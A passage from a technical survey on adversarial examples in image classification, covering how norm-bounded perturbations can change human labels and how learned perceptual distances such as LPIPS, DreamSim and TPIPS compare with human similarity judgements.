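Forty people then classified the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. All forty agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched images. The table gives the share of altered digits for which at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% | not reported |
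| ∞-norm, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ∞-norm, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automatic search missed many label-changing versions that a person could make by hand. At 0.4, it found one for just over a third of the digits, while a person using an image editor made one for nearly nine in ten.

For 87% of the test digits, one model was proven to give the original, correct label to every version within 0.4. Its labels matched people's about 60% of the time on the automatically made digits (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and 12% of the time on the hand-made ones, about as often as guessing would.

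The proof was correct, and the model behaved as guaranteed, giving the original label to 96% of the automatically made digits. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people on roughly 63% of those digits, the share whose label hadn't changed, and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The low scores therefore mainly reflect how often the alterations changed the label people gave, which the guarantee didn't cover.

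Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that can give the same answer even when an image changes visibly. It first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, with the threshold at 0.5. If every pixel in an image of a digit is 0 or 1, changing each by up to 0.4 can't move any of them across the threshold, so the answer can't change. A person looking at the changed image may see a new grey stroke at 0.4 and an old one faded to 0.6.

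When Tramèr and colleagues trained models to be stable over a larger radius, raising it from 0 to 0.4, the models agreed less often with people on the digits whose label had changed. Even models trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Some of these comparisons rest on few images, since only 21 of the automatically made digits at 0.3 had changed their label. The ordinary model agreed with people on only a third of those.

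Such models still do well on normal tests, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to features that predict the label in the dataset without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made the models rely less on such features and brought their answers closer to people's, though the models trained with large radii still did worse than the ordinary model.

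### How far the result carries to photographs

The derivation applies to both photographs and digits, because it requires only a misaligned norm and a radius that is too large. Experiments must determine whether commonly used radii are too large. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought the problem was mostly hidden for photographs because nobody could train models to withstand changes large enough to expose it.

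Better-trained models have since made it visible on small photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten categories. The classifier withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.7% of the 10,000 test pictures, a record at the time. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, the usual limit. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the classifier.

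They judged that 727 of these pictures no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the 727, most people chose the same wrong label as the classifier. The others showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on the full altered test set, assuming they would correctly label every picture that the classifier did. Leaving out the 727 pictures raises the classifier's score to 79.5%.

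The classifier changed its answer in these cases, so it wasn't excessively invariant, but the scoring rule required it to be. About 280 pictures, just under 3% of the test set, looked like something else to most of the raters, and a model could get credit for them only by keeping the old label. The judgments of three raters from the research team are weak evidence for an exact figure. But the effect isn't limited to thumbnails, since Gaziv and colleagues had already used bigger changes to alter the category that people saw in larger photographs.

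Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, provides further evidence by searching for changes of at least a given Euclidean length that leave a classifier's answer unchanged. At a length of 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked classifier still gave every picture its original label with almost complete confidence, while a separately trained classifier recognised only 48.5% of them. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the model. However, many of the pictures become coloured noise, so the oracle would mark them as garbage. This failure differs from reading a 5 as a 3, and Tramèr and colleagues exclude it from their definition.

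### Projected Displacement

If one radius can't suit every input and direction, labelled data might show which directions are dangerous. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a measure called Projected Displacement, which scores a change by how far it moves an image towards known images with other labels.

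Let x be the original image, δ the change, and z a training image with a different label. The score is

PD(x, δ) = max over z of max(⟨δ, z − x⟩, 0) / (β ‖z − x‖²)

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies corresponding numbers and adds the results, ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length, and β is a constant, normally ½. The fraction measures what share of the way to z the change covers, ignoring any sideways movement, and then divides that share by β. Going halfway to a differently labelled image therefore scores at least 1, and going the whole way at least 2.

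Suppose x is the point (0, 0), with differently labelled images at (4, 0) and (0, 10). Three changes of Euclidean length 2 then get different scores. The change (2, 0) scores 2/(½ × 4) = 1. The change (0, 2) scores 2/(½ × 10) = 0.4, because the image in that direction is farther away. The change (−2, 0) scores 0, because it points away from the first image and at a right angle to the direction of the second.

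An exact version replaces the distance to z with the distance to the true boundary between labels. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every label-changing perturbation then scores above 1, so any perturbation that scores 1 or less preserves the label. In the sign task, moving from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0 and moving from 0.1 to −0.1 scores 2, so the move that changes the label now correctly scores higher. But the exact version needs the true boundaries, which only the oracle could supply. The practical version instead uses 50 representative training images per category and a guessed value of ½ for β.

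On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the practical version corrects some of the worst errors of norms. Muthukumar and colleagues altered a picture of rose hips in four ways, and in each case the largest change to any pixel value was 240 levels out of 255.

| Change to the picture | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|
| Stronger colour saturation | 0.38 |
| Random noise | 0.82 |
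| Motion blur | 1.30 |
| Change to another category | 3.16 |

They also averaged scores over 5,000 photographs for each of 150 combinations of corruption and severity. The ∞-norm couldn't separate the label-preserving corruptions from replacing the photograph with one from another category. Projected Displacement separated most of them. It did about as well as DreamSim, a distance learned from human judgements, without needing that data.

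The mistakes follow a pattern, with brightening and weather effects scoring much higher than compression and noise. For a picture of a lionfish, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports high-severity scores of 0.12 for image compression, 0.51 for random noise, 1.41 for brightening, 1.87 for fog and 2.53 for snow. Muthukumar and colleagues attribute the high scores for weather to the loss of most of the signal. Another likely cause is that the measure still works on raw pixel values, so brightening a picture moves it closer to every bright picture in another category.

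Small changes that alter an image's meaning are a more serious problem. In these experiments, each label-changing perturbation replaced one whole photograph with another. By the formula, a change of Euclidean length L can score 1 only if a differently labelled representative lies within 2L of the original. Switching the traffic light from red to green in the 224 by 224 pixel photograph has a length of about 9.8, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The switch could therefore score 1 only if the representatives included a differently labelled photograph within about 20 of the original, presumably one of the same junction with the green lamp lit. The median distance between two photographs in the set that Gaziv and colleagues used was 132, and at that distance the switch could score no more than 0.15.

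Task information can help a little. One variant counts only the pixels inside a mask around the main object. In one example, masking lowered the score for a change confined to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the score for a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. For the traffic light, an evaluator would still need both a mask around the lamps and representatives that show them in the other state.

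Muthukumar and colleagues also used Projected Displacement to rescore image classifiers trained to withstand small changes, under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. The best classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32%, and the lowest-ranked classifier rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking another model. The rise is weak evidence for their view that the measure had removed unsafe changes, because shrinking the set of allowed changes can never lower a model's true worst-case accuracy. They also limited Projected Displacement to 16/255, or about 0.06, far below the theoretical threshold of 1. They used ordinary attacks and reduced the changes afterwards to fit this limit, so an attack designed for the measure might lower the scores again.

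Muthukumar and colleagues say the measure isn't designed to detect inputs unlike the training data, or to rank two label-preserving changes by how different they look. They therefore consider two-alternative forced-choice tests outside its scope and don't offer it as a replacement for a perceptual distance.

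## Image distances learned from human judgements

Many researchers now measure perceptual distance with a metric built from neural networks and fitted to people's choices. These learned distances are much better than pixel norms at predicting which of two changes people find smaller. There is weaker evidence that their values can also be used to set the size of a perturbation.

### A measure designed by hand

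The best-known earlier alternative to the norm is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004. It compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and structure, and averages the results. For one pair of patches,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean pixel values of the patches, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when both patches are bright in the same places. The small constants a and b keep the fraction stable when a patch is almost uniform. Identical patches score 1. Brightening every pixel by the same small amount changes only the means, so it lowers the score only slightly.

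SSIM still compares values at matching positions, so it fails on the one-pixel stripes from earlier. Shifting them by one pixel leaves the means and variances unchanged but reverses the sign of the covariance, so the score falls almost to −1, the lowest possible. A blank mid-grey card has no covariance with the stripes and scores about 0. Like the Euclidean distance, SSIM therefore rates the grey card as closer to the stripes than their shifted copy is.

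### Fitting a distance to votes

Zhang and colleagues built a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in five steps.

1. Take an image patch of 64 by 64 pixels and make two distorted versions. The 425 distortions included noise, blur and warping as well as the mistakes of real programs, such as those that sharpen or colour photographs.
2. Ask people which version is closer to the original, and record the share of votes for each. The whole collection, known as BAPPS, holds 484,000 judgements. According to *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026), which still uses it as a test, five people judged each test triplet.
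3. Run the original and each version through an image classifier, and keep the activations (the numbers that its internal layers compute) at every position in several layers.
4. Compare the activations position by position, giving some of them more weight than others, and add up the differences.
5. Adjust the weights until a small extra network can predict the votes from the two distances.

The distance between an original x and a distorted version x₀ is

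d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖ w_l ⊙ (y_l,h,w − y⁰_l,h,w) ‖²

Layer l has H_l rows and W_l columns of positions. The vector y_l,h,w contains the activations for x at row h and column w, scaled to length 1, and y⁰_l,h,w is the corresponding vector for x₀. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each activation difference by its own weight from the vector w_l.

Suppose a layer has two activations per position, and at one position they are (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the distorted version. Scaling both to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each activation. With both weights at 1, the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If training on the votes lowers the first weight to 0.5, it contributes (0.5 × 0.2)² + 0.2² = 0.05.

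LPIPS averages over positions, so it measures changes in small but important details poorly. Suppose a light changing from red to green affects 0.5% of the positions in an early layer. The squared distance between two unit-length vectors of non-negative activations is at most 2, so with all weights at 1 the change can add at most 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 to that layer's total.

Fitting to human votes matters less than one might expect. *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023) recounts that activations from ordinary classifiers came close to human performance on BAPPS before any such fitting. The choice of network matters more than one might expect, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that more accurate classifiers can make worse distances. Many researchers still compute LPIPS with AlexNet, a classifier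 from 2012.

### What DreamSim changed

The BAPPS patches are too small to show much of a scene, so the votes mostly concern texture, blur and colour. DreamSim (Stephanie Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses whole synthetic images that can differ in pose, viewpoint or the number of objects. Its dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets. *DiffSim* (2024), a study of similarity measures based on image generators, used the 2,120 triplets set aside for testing.

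DreamSim also compares images as wholes. As Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, describe it, three large vision networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) each produce an embedding of the image, and DreamSim joins the three into one list f(x). The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two such lists, so it is 0 when they point the same way. Training then adjusts the networks themselves. If people judged x₁ closer to the reference x than x₀, the penalty is

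max(0, 0.05 + d(x, x₁) − d(x, x₀))

With distances of 0.30 and 0.33, the order is right but the gap is only 0.03, which leaves a penalty of 0.02. The penalty is zero for any gap of at least 0.05, so the votes don't determine whether the gap should be 0.06 or 0.6.

DreamSim agrees with the human choice on 96.2% of the NIGHTS test triplets. Every measure scores much lower on BAPPS, but scores on the two datasets can't be compared directly, because each NIGHTS triplet has a single correct answer while BAPPS keeps the split in the human votes.

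### Agreement on order, without units

The BAPPS score rates a distance by the share of people who agree with it, as *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) explains. If four out of five people judged the first version closer, a distance that also puts the first version closer scores 0.8, and one that puts the second closer scores 0.2. A tie scores 0.5. In the tests reported in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, SSIM averages 60.3%, LPIPS 68.6% and people 73.9%, while guessing gives 50%.

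The human figure is the chance that two randomly chosen people agree, so it is not an upper limit on a distance's score. When the true split is four to one, that chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whereas a distance that always matches the majority scores 0.8. A distance could therefore beat the human figure without detecting anything that people miss.

A good score shows that a distance usually puts two changes to the same picture in the right order, but not that its units are meaningful. Squaring every distance keeps the order and the score the same, but it turns 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.01 and 0.04, so the second distance is four times the first instead of twice. And because both versions in a triplet share a reference, multiplying all the distances from a single reference by ten wouldn't change the score either.

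The split in the vote gives some information about the size of a difference, since a five-to-nil vote suggests a clearer difference than three to two. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) uses this information by modelling the vote counts. This is an improvement, but raters still never compare a change to one picture with a change to another, and an evaluator needs that comparison to apply changes of equal severity across a test set.

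The SUSS study tested more directly whether distances are comparable across types of distortion, using 81 photographs with 25 types of distortion and human ratings of each result. Among distortions that people had rated as about equally strong, it measured how much the distribution of distances for each type differed from the overall distribution, with zero meaning a perfect match. For LPIPS, the difference was 0.07 for noise, 0.22 for colour changes and 0.23 for brightness changes. Noise and brightening tuned to the same LPIPS value may therefore look quite unequal in strength.

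### Thresholds for shifts, rotations, scale and colour

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, tested the metrics' units against changes that people barely notice. A distance is above zero for any change, so it has no natural threshold for noticeable changes, and they had to set one.

The researchers first fitted a curve that converted each metric's values to a common scale of human ratings from 0 to 1. Five observers then made 1,500 forced choices of the distorted picture in a pair. They were right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, at 0.44 on the common scale. For each metric, the researchers could then find, for example, the rotation angle at which its converted distance reached 0.44, and compare it with the angle at which people began to pick out rotated pictures.

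The table shows the thresholds for ImageNet photographs. DISTS and PIM are two other learned metrics, and PIM was trained on neighbouring video frames without human judgements. PerceptNet is modelled on the early stages of human vision.

| | Shift (degrees of visual angle) | Rotation (degrees) | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.23 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Euclidean distance | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.8% |
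| SSIM | 0.033 | 0.15 | 0.7% |
| LPIPS | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.9% |
| DISTS | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.8% |
| PerceptNet | 0.036 | 0.22 | 0.8% |
| PIM | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.9% |

On these photographs, the LPIPS threshold for a visible rotation is about a twenty-fourth of the angle that people need to notice one, and LPIPS does no better than SSIM. DISTS and PIM come closest to human judgements on shifts, although their margins of error (0.15 and 0.13) are about as large as the thresholds. For changes in the colour of the lighting, PIM is closest on photographs and DISTS on small images. No metric is close to human judgements on all four kinds of change.

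The direction of the error also varies. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, LPIPS was insensitive to enlargements of up to 6%, twice the human threshold, and on handwritten digits its rotation threshold of 3.7 degrees almost exactly matched the human one. A correction factor calculated on one dataset would therefore increase the error on another.

The human thresholds may be too high, because observers had to pick the distorted picture, and someone may see that two photographs differ by a slight shift without knowing which is the original. This could hardly explain a factor of 24 for rotation, though, because a tilted horizon or wall often shows which picture was rotated.

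### Metrics outside the task they learned

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024) asked in *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* whether a metric tuned on one kind of judgement measures similarity in general. Their benchmark, UniSim-Bench, combines 25 datasets in seven tasks. Four are forced choices: which image is closer to a reference, which image fits a caption, which caption fits an image, and which image has higher quality. The other three tasks are to judge attributes such as brightness, find the odd one out of three images, and retrieve pictures of the same landmark.

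Several of the metrics started from the same small version of CLIP, so the effect of tuning is easy to see. The version of DreamSim tested uses only that network instead of three. LIQE learned from ratings of image quality, and the study's own model, UniSim, was tuned on all four forced-choice tasks.

| Tuning of the same network | Image similarity | Image quality | Odd one out | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
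| None (CLIP) | 78.0 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 43.8 |
| DreamSim | 85.7 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 38.0 |
| LIQE | 74.4 | 88.2 | 60.1 | 18.8 |
| UniSim | 80.7 | 85.3 | 61.9 | 34.2 |

Each metric improved most on its own task and lost about ten points on the odd-one-out task. Training on more tasks improved results on those tasks but not on the new ones. A UniSim model built on a small language model scored 24.2% on the odd-one-out task, below the 33% expected from guessing.

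Some of this loss may come from different definitions of similarity, since the correct answers in the odd-one-out task came from category names, not votes. Given two dogs and a car, the car is the obvious odd one out by category, but one of the dogs could easily match it in colour and layout. DreamSim's training rewards sensitivity to such features. The models tested are also small by current standards. Still, they all used the same kind of network and tuning method, so the result is decent evidence that training on votes about one question doesn't produce an all-purpose distance.

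### LPIPS as a limit on perturbations

A learned distance can replace the norm in the definition of a perturbation set. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) allowed every change that kept the LPIPS distance below a limit, whether it altered pixel values, warped the picture slightly or recoloured it. A norm would need very different limits to allow these kinds of change.

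A test of the idea used 14,000 same-or-different judgements on 2,800 pairs of images, with seven methods of altering pictures at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for each method and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This is a strong result for averages, but it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change to a particular photograph, and a limit on individual changes relies on such predictions.

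Training a classifier against changes within the LPIPS limit made it more robust to kinds of change it hadn't been trained on. On photographs in 100 categories, it classified 32.5% of the pictures correctly under all five of the other attacks, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained with a Euclidean limit and 0.5% for one trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. On unaltered pictures, the LPIPS-trained classifier was 72.6% accurate, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary classifier. The strongest attack within the LPIPS limit still reduced the LPIPS-trained classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

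Two studies can both set a limit of "LPIPS below 0.5" and allow very different changes, because they may compute the distance differently. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, left out the fitted weights and took the square root of the total, so a limit of 0.5 in their units would be 0.25 in the formula above with every weight at 1.

### Small changes that overturn a judgement

LPIPS and DreamSim are neural networks, so a computer can search for small pixel changes that change their outputs a lot, as it can with a classifier. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took the 12,227 BAPPS test triplets on which all the voters had agreed. In each triplet, they altered the version with the smaller metric distance to the original until the other version had the smaller distance. One search could change every pixel value by up to about 4 levels out of 255, and another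 could change only one pixel.

| Measure | Agreed with the unanimous vote | Of those, overturned by small changes throughout | Of those, overturned by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than the Euclidean distance did, but its judgements were much easier to overturn. DISTS shows that a distance can agree with people without being so easy to overturn, at least for changes spread over the whole picture. The researchers judged for themselves that the changes were imperceptible. A single bright pixel in such a small patch may sometimes be visible, but nobody would expect it to reverse a unanimous vote.

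Some of the altered images also produced wrong judgements from metrics that the search had not used. Slight warps designed to cause errors in LPIPS reversed only 4% of SSIM's correct judgements but 31% of PIM's, even though PIM tolerates small shifts well.

These attacks make a metric assign a large distance to a change that people can hardly see. For a limit on perturbations, the opposite error is more worrying, because a search could find an obvious change that the metric scores as within the limit. For example, the SUSS study started from a distorted picture and adjusted its pixels to minimise the LPIPS distance from the original. The distance fell to a level that normally indicates an imperceptible difference, but visible artefacts still covered the picture.

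Errors in LPIPS matter more when a computer searches for changes within an LPIPS limit, because the search will tend to find the places where LPIPS is wrong. An evaluator who blurs photographs with a fixed recipe and then measures them with LPIPS isn't searching for its mistakes, and can expect roughly its ordinary accuracy.

### Two attempted repairs

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) refitted the LPIPS weights to predict the human votes even as a second process altered one of the two distorted patches to cause as much error as possible.

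The gains on BAPPS were modest. When one of the patches was attacked with pixel changes of up to 8/255, agreement with the votes rose from 64.2% to 66.3% for traditional distortions and from 70.0% to 75.2% for neural-network distortions, but fell slightly for colourised images, from 58.7% to 58.0%. The trade-off was that agreement on unaltered patches with traditional distortions fell from 74.6% to 70.9%, more than it rose under attack. Agreement on unaltered patches in the other categories hardly changed.

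More strikingly, Ghazanfari and colleagues found nearly invisible changes that pushed the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for almost every photograph in a test set, while the R-LPIPS distances stayed far lower. This comparison also depends on the units. If the new weights were simply smaller, every R-LPIPS distance would shrink, including those for changes that people can see. The 0.5 threshold also came from Laidlaw and colleagues' version of LPIPS, which takes a square root and has no weights. Classifiers trained against LPIPS changes almost always failed under R-LPIPS changes with the same limit of 0.5, but that limit may allow larger changes on the new scale.

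LipSim, also from Ghazanfari's group, comes with a proof. Its network can never move an embedding further than the Euclidean length of the change to the image, and every embedding has length 1. Cosine distance is then 1 minus the product f(x)·f(x₁), so the gap between the distances to two alternatives is

d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) = f(x) · (f(x₁) − f(x₀))

A change δ to the reference x moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so it can move the gap by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. If the gap is 0.1 and the embeddings of the two alternatives are 0.4 apart, a change to the reference must have norm at least 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 to reverse the judgement.

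| Euclidean length of the change to the reference | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% |

A perturbation of length 2, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by little more than one level out of 255. A perturbation of this length is enough to make DreamSim wrong on 99% of the NIGHTS triplets. LipSim is far more robust, but on unaltered images it agrees with human judgements about as often as CLIP does before any training on votes (85.1% in UniSim-Bench), so it loses roughly as much agreement as that training had added.

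The table gives results against a particular search, and the proof covers far fewer triplets. For the version of LipSim with the best guarantee at a length of 0.14, the judgement was both correct and provably stable for 66% of the triplets at that length and 23% at 0.42. The guarantee also makes Euclidean distance a constraint on the metric, because a change of small Euclidean length can have only a small effect on the embedding, even if it matters a lot to a viewer.

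### Newer distances and the choice of training objective

Some recent distances avoid the classifier altogether. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* derives one from a network that removes noise from images, so that the distance reflects which images are common and which are rare. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* describes another, which treats similarity as a probability. For each image X, a network predicts a normal distribution over slightly shifted, rotated, enlarged or recoloured versions that people would hardly tell from the original. The score for a second image Y is high if Y would be a likely member of that set:

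SUSS(X, Y) = Σ_c w_c log p(Y_c | X_c)

The sum runs over four components c: colour, and brightness at three levels of detail. Votes determine the four weights w_c. For a normal distribution, the main part of each term is a squared Euclidean distance after a linear transformation that the network computes for the image. This transformation shrinks differences that people tend to ignore, such as a small shift, and enlarges the others. Plotting the transformed differences as a map shows which pixels lowered the score, which is much harder to see with LPIPS.

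SUSS scores are usually more consistent than LPIPS scores, but they predict human votes less well. In the test with equally strong distortions, SUSS was the most consistent of the eight measures for six of the eight distortion types. For colour changes, it had 0.05 and LPIPS had 0.22 (lower is more consistent). It did badly on sharpness and contrast, at 0.51. On BAPPS, its best version reached 64.3%, four percentage points below LPIPS, even after further training on BAPPS votes. Swapping the two images also changes the SUSS score, so an evaluator has to state which one is the original.

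The classifier underneath LPIPS was trained only to name objects, and a different training objective might give more human-like activations. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by training the same network with different mixtures of two objectives. One rewards the right label for an image, and the other rewards a good model of which images are likely to occur. A parameter α sets the mixture, from 0 (labels only) to 1 (images only).

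On BAPPS, the best mixture was at α = 0.6. It had the highest forced-choice score of all the models compared, and scored 57.5% at predicting which pairs people could tell apart, against 58.4% for the best ordinary classifier. The best α also lay between the extremes on five other comparisons with people, which covered judgements of gloss, uncertainty about labels, errors on distorted images, reliance on shape, and attention to parts of an object.

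That pattern could arise by chance, since six winners picked at random from the eleven settings of α would all avoid the two ends about 30% of the time. Most winners fell around 0.5 to 0.6, which is better evidence that a mixture helps. But the best setting ranged from 0.3 for attention to object parts to 0.8 for uncertainty about labels, so Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that likeness to human vision isn't a single quantity. An evaluator can't assume that the network that best predicts votes on distorted patches will also match people on what a particular test measures.

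## How the task and the aspect in question change what counts as similar

How similar people find two things depends on why they are comparing them and on what else is in view. Psychologists showed this decades before anyone trained a distance on human judgments. LPIPS and DreamSim, by contrast, return one number for a pair of images, regardless of purpose or context.

### Where human judgements break the rules of distance

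A mathematical distance has to satisfy the axioms of minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that human judgements of similarity can break each of them.

Minimality requires every object to be at distance zero from itself and no distance to be negative: d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0. But people recognise some identical pairs as identical more reliably than others. In recognition experiments, they mistake some objects for one particular other object more often than they identify them correctly.

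Symmetry requires d(a, b) = d(b, a). Tversky asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, reversing the order within each pair for the second group. On average, the students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. When 69 other students chose how to phrase a comparison, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse.

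Order matters for simple shapes too. In another experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash one after the other, knowing in advance which was the standard. They wrongly called the letters identical 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was the simpler letter.

The triangle inequality requires d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so two things that are both very close to a third can't be far apart. In Tversky's counterexample, Jamaica resembled Cuba, its neighbour, and Cuba resembled Russia, its political ally, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. This doesn't strictly refute the axiom, because similarity ratings have no fixed zero and adding a large enough constant to every distance between different countries would restore the inequality.

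The example switches from geography to politics halfway through. If the question is only about geography, Cuba is far from Russia and the triangle inequality holds, so stating the task can remove this kind of violation. It wouldn't obviously remove the asymmetry between letters, where shape was the only thing to compare. Tversky still considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings, and a perturbation test has a natural direction anyway, from the original to the changed version.

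### Shared and distinctive features

Tversky proposed comparing features instead of measuring distances. If A and B are the sets of features that a and b have, then

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the shared features, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose each stroke of a letter adds 1 to f, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.4. E has all three strokes of F plus one more. The similarity of F to E is then 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, while the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

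The weight people give to a feature depends on the question. When Tversky asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% of people chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. His explanation is that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive features when they judge difference, and the two Germanys, as the better-known pair, had more of both. So asking a panel which version is most similar to the original may not give the exact reverse of asking which is most different.

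How prominent a feature is also depends on what else people can see. Tversky showed people a drawing of a face with a neutral expression and asked which of three other faces was most similar to it. When the three were a frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% chose one of the smiling faces. When he replaced the other smiling face with a second frowning one, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% chose the remaining smiling one. Similarly, panels may judge a slightly dimmed photograph differently depending on whether they see it among heavily blurred photographs or other dimmed ones.

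### Similar in what respect?

*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) addresses a challenge from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had argued that calling two things similar means little until someone says in what respects. Any two things share endlessly many properties, so whether they are similar depends on which properties count.

People partly settled what counted as similar while making the comparison. In one experiment, 24 students listed the common and distinctive features of pairs of drawings. One drawing had a protrusion that could pass for a fourth prong. Students tended to describe this drawing as having three prongs when its partner clearly had three, and four when its partner clearly had four. Across all the ambiguous drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions per drawing matched the partner drawing and 4.86 conflicted with it.

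In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 9. When the pairs appeared separately, students rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam (5.2) than to sunset (4.6). When all three words appeared together, they rated sunrise as more similar to sunset (6.4) than to sunbeam (5.7). Medin and colleagues suggest that people focus on the contrast when they see two opposites alone, and that a third word draws attention to what the opposites share.

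Medin and colleagues conclude that similarity varies systematically, and note that people agree fairly well in their ratings. This is encouraging for evaluators, who can tell the panel which respect matters instead of leaving them to infer it.

### One change and four tasks

Suppose a photograph shows five green tomatoes in a box with a price tag that reads "3". In a second photograph, the tomatoes are red and everything else is the same. The first row of the table shows how this change affects four tasks, and the other rows cover two other changes to the original photograph.

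| Change | Name the food | Judge ripeness by colour | Read the tag | Count the tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tomatoes become red | Same answer | New answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| The 3 becomes an 8 | Same answer | Same answer | New answer | Same answer |
| One tomato disappears | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | New answer |

A model that gives the same answer for green and red tomatoes is right if the task is to name them, but excessively invariant if the task is to judge their ripeness.

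No single distance can rank these changes correctly for every task. The picture with a missing tomato should be closer to the original than the picture with red tomatoes when the task is judging ripeness, but further away when the task is counting. A distance that takes only two images as input orders these pictures the same way for both tasks, and rescaling it doesn't change the order.

Some aspects are hard to separate from the object itself. If green apples replace the green tomatoes, the colour hardly changes, but the correct answer about ripeness may change, because a green apple may be ripe while a green tomato usually isn't. A count, by contrast, shouldn't depend on what the objects are.

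### A distance that takes the aspect as an input

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected 1,044,495 human votes on 24,342 image triplets and used them to train a distance called TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity). For each vote, a person picked the odd one out of three pictures according to a stated aspect, such as the lighting or a cat's pose. The aspects are free text, and each triplet has about ten of them, including "overall".

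They built the dataset in four steps.

1. A language model wrote three variations of an image description, spreading the differences among them. For a golden retriever in a park, one picture might be odd in the dog's pose, another in the lighting and the third in the colour of the trees.
2. An image generator produced a picture from each description.
3. GPT-5.2 removed any aspects that didn't visibly vary and added others that did.
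4. Five people assigned each aspect to the picture that differed most in that respect, or chose "can't tell".

Different pictures in the test must be odd in different respects. Otherwise, a distance that does not depend on the question could still get every answer right.

A distance compares two images, but the votes concern three. Wang and colleagues connect them by assuming that people are likely to pick an image as the odd one out when the other two are similar. Let s₁₂ be the predicted similarity of images 1 and 2 for the stated aspect, and likewise for the other pairs. The predicted probability that someone picks image 3 is

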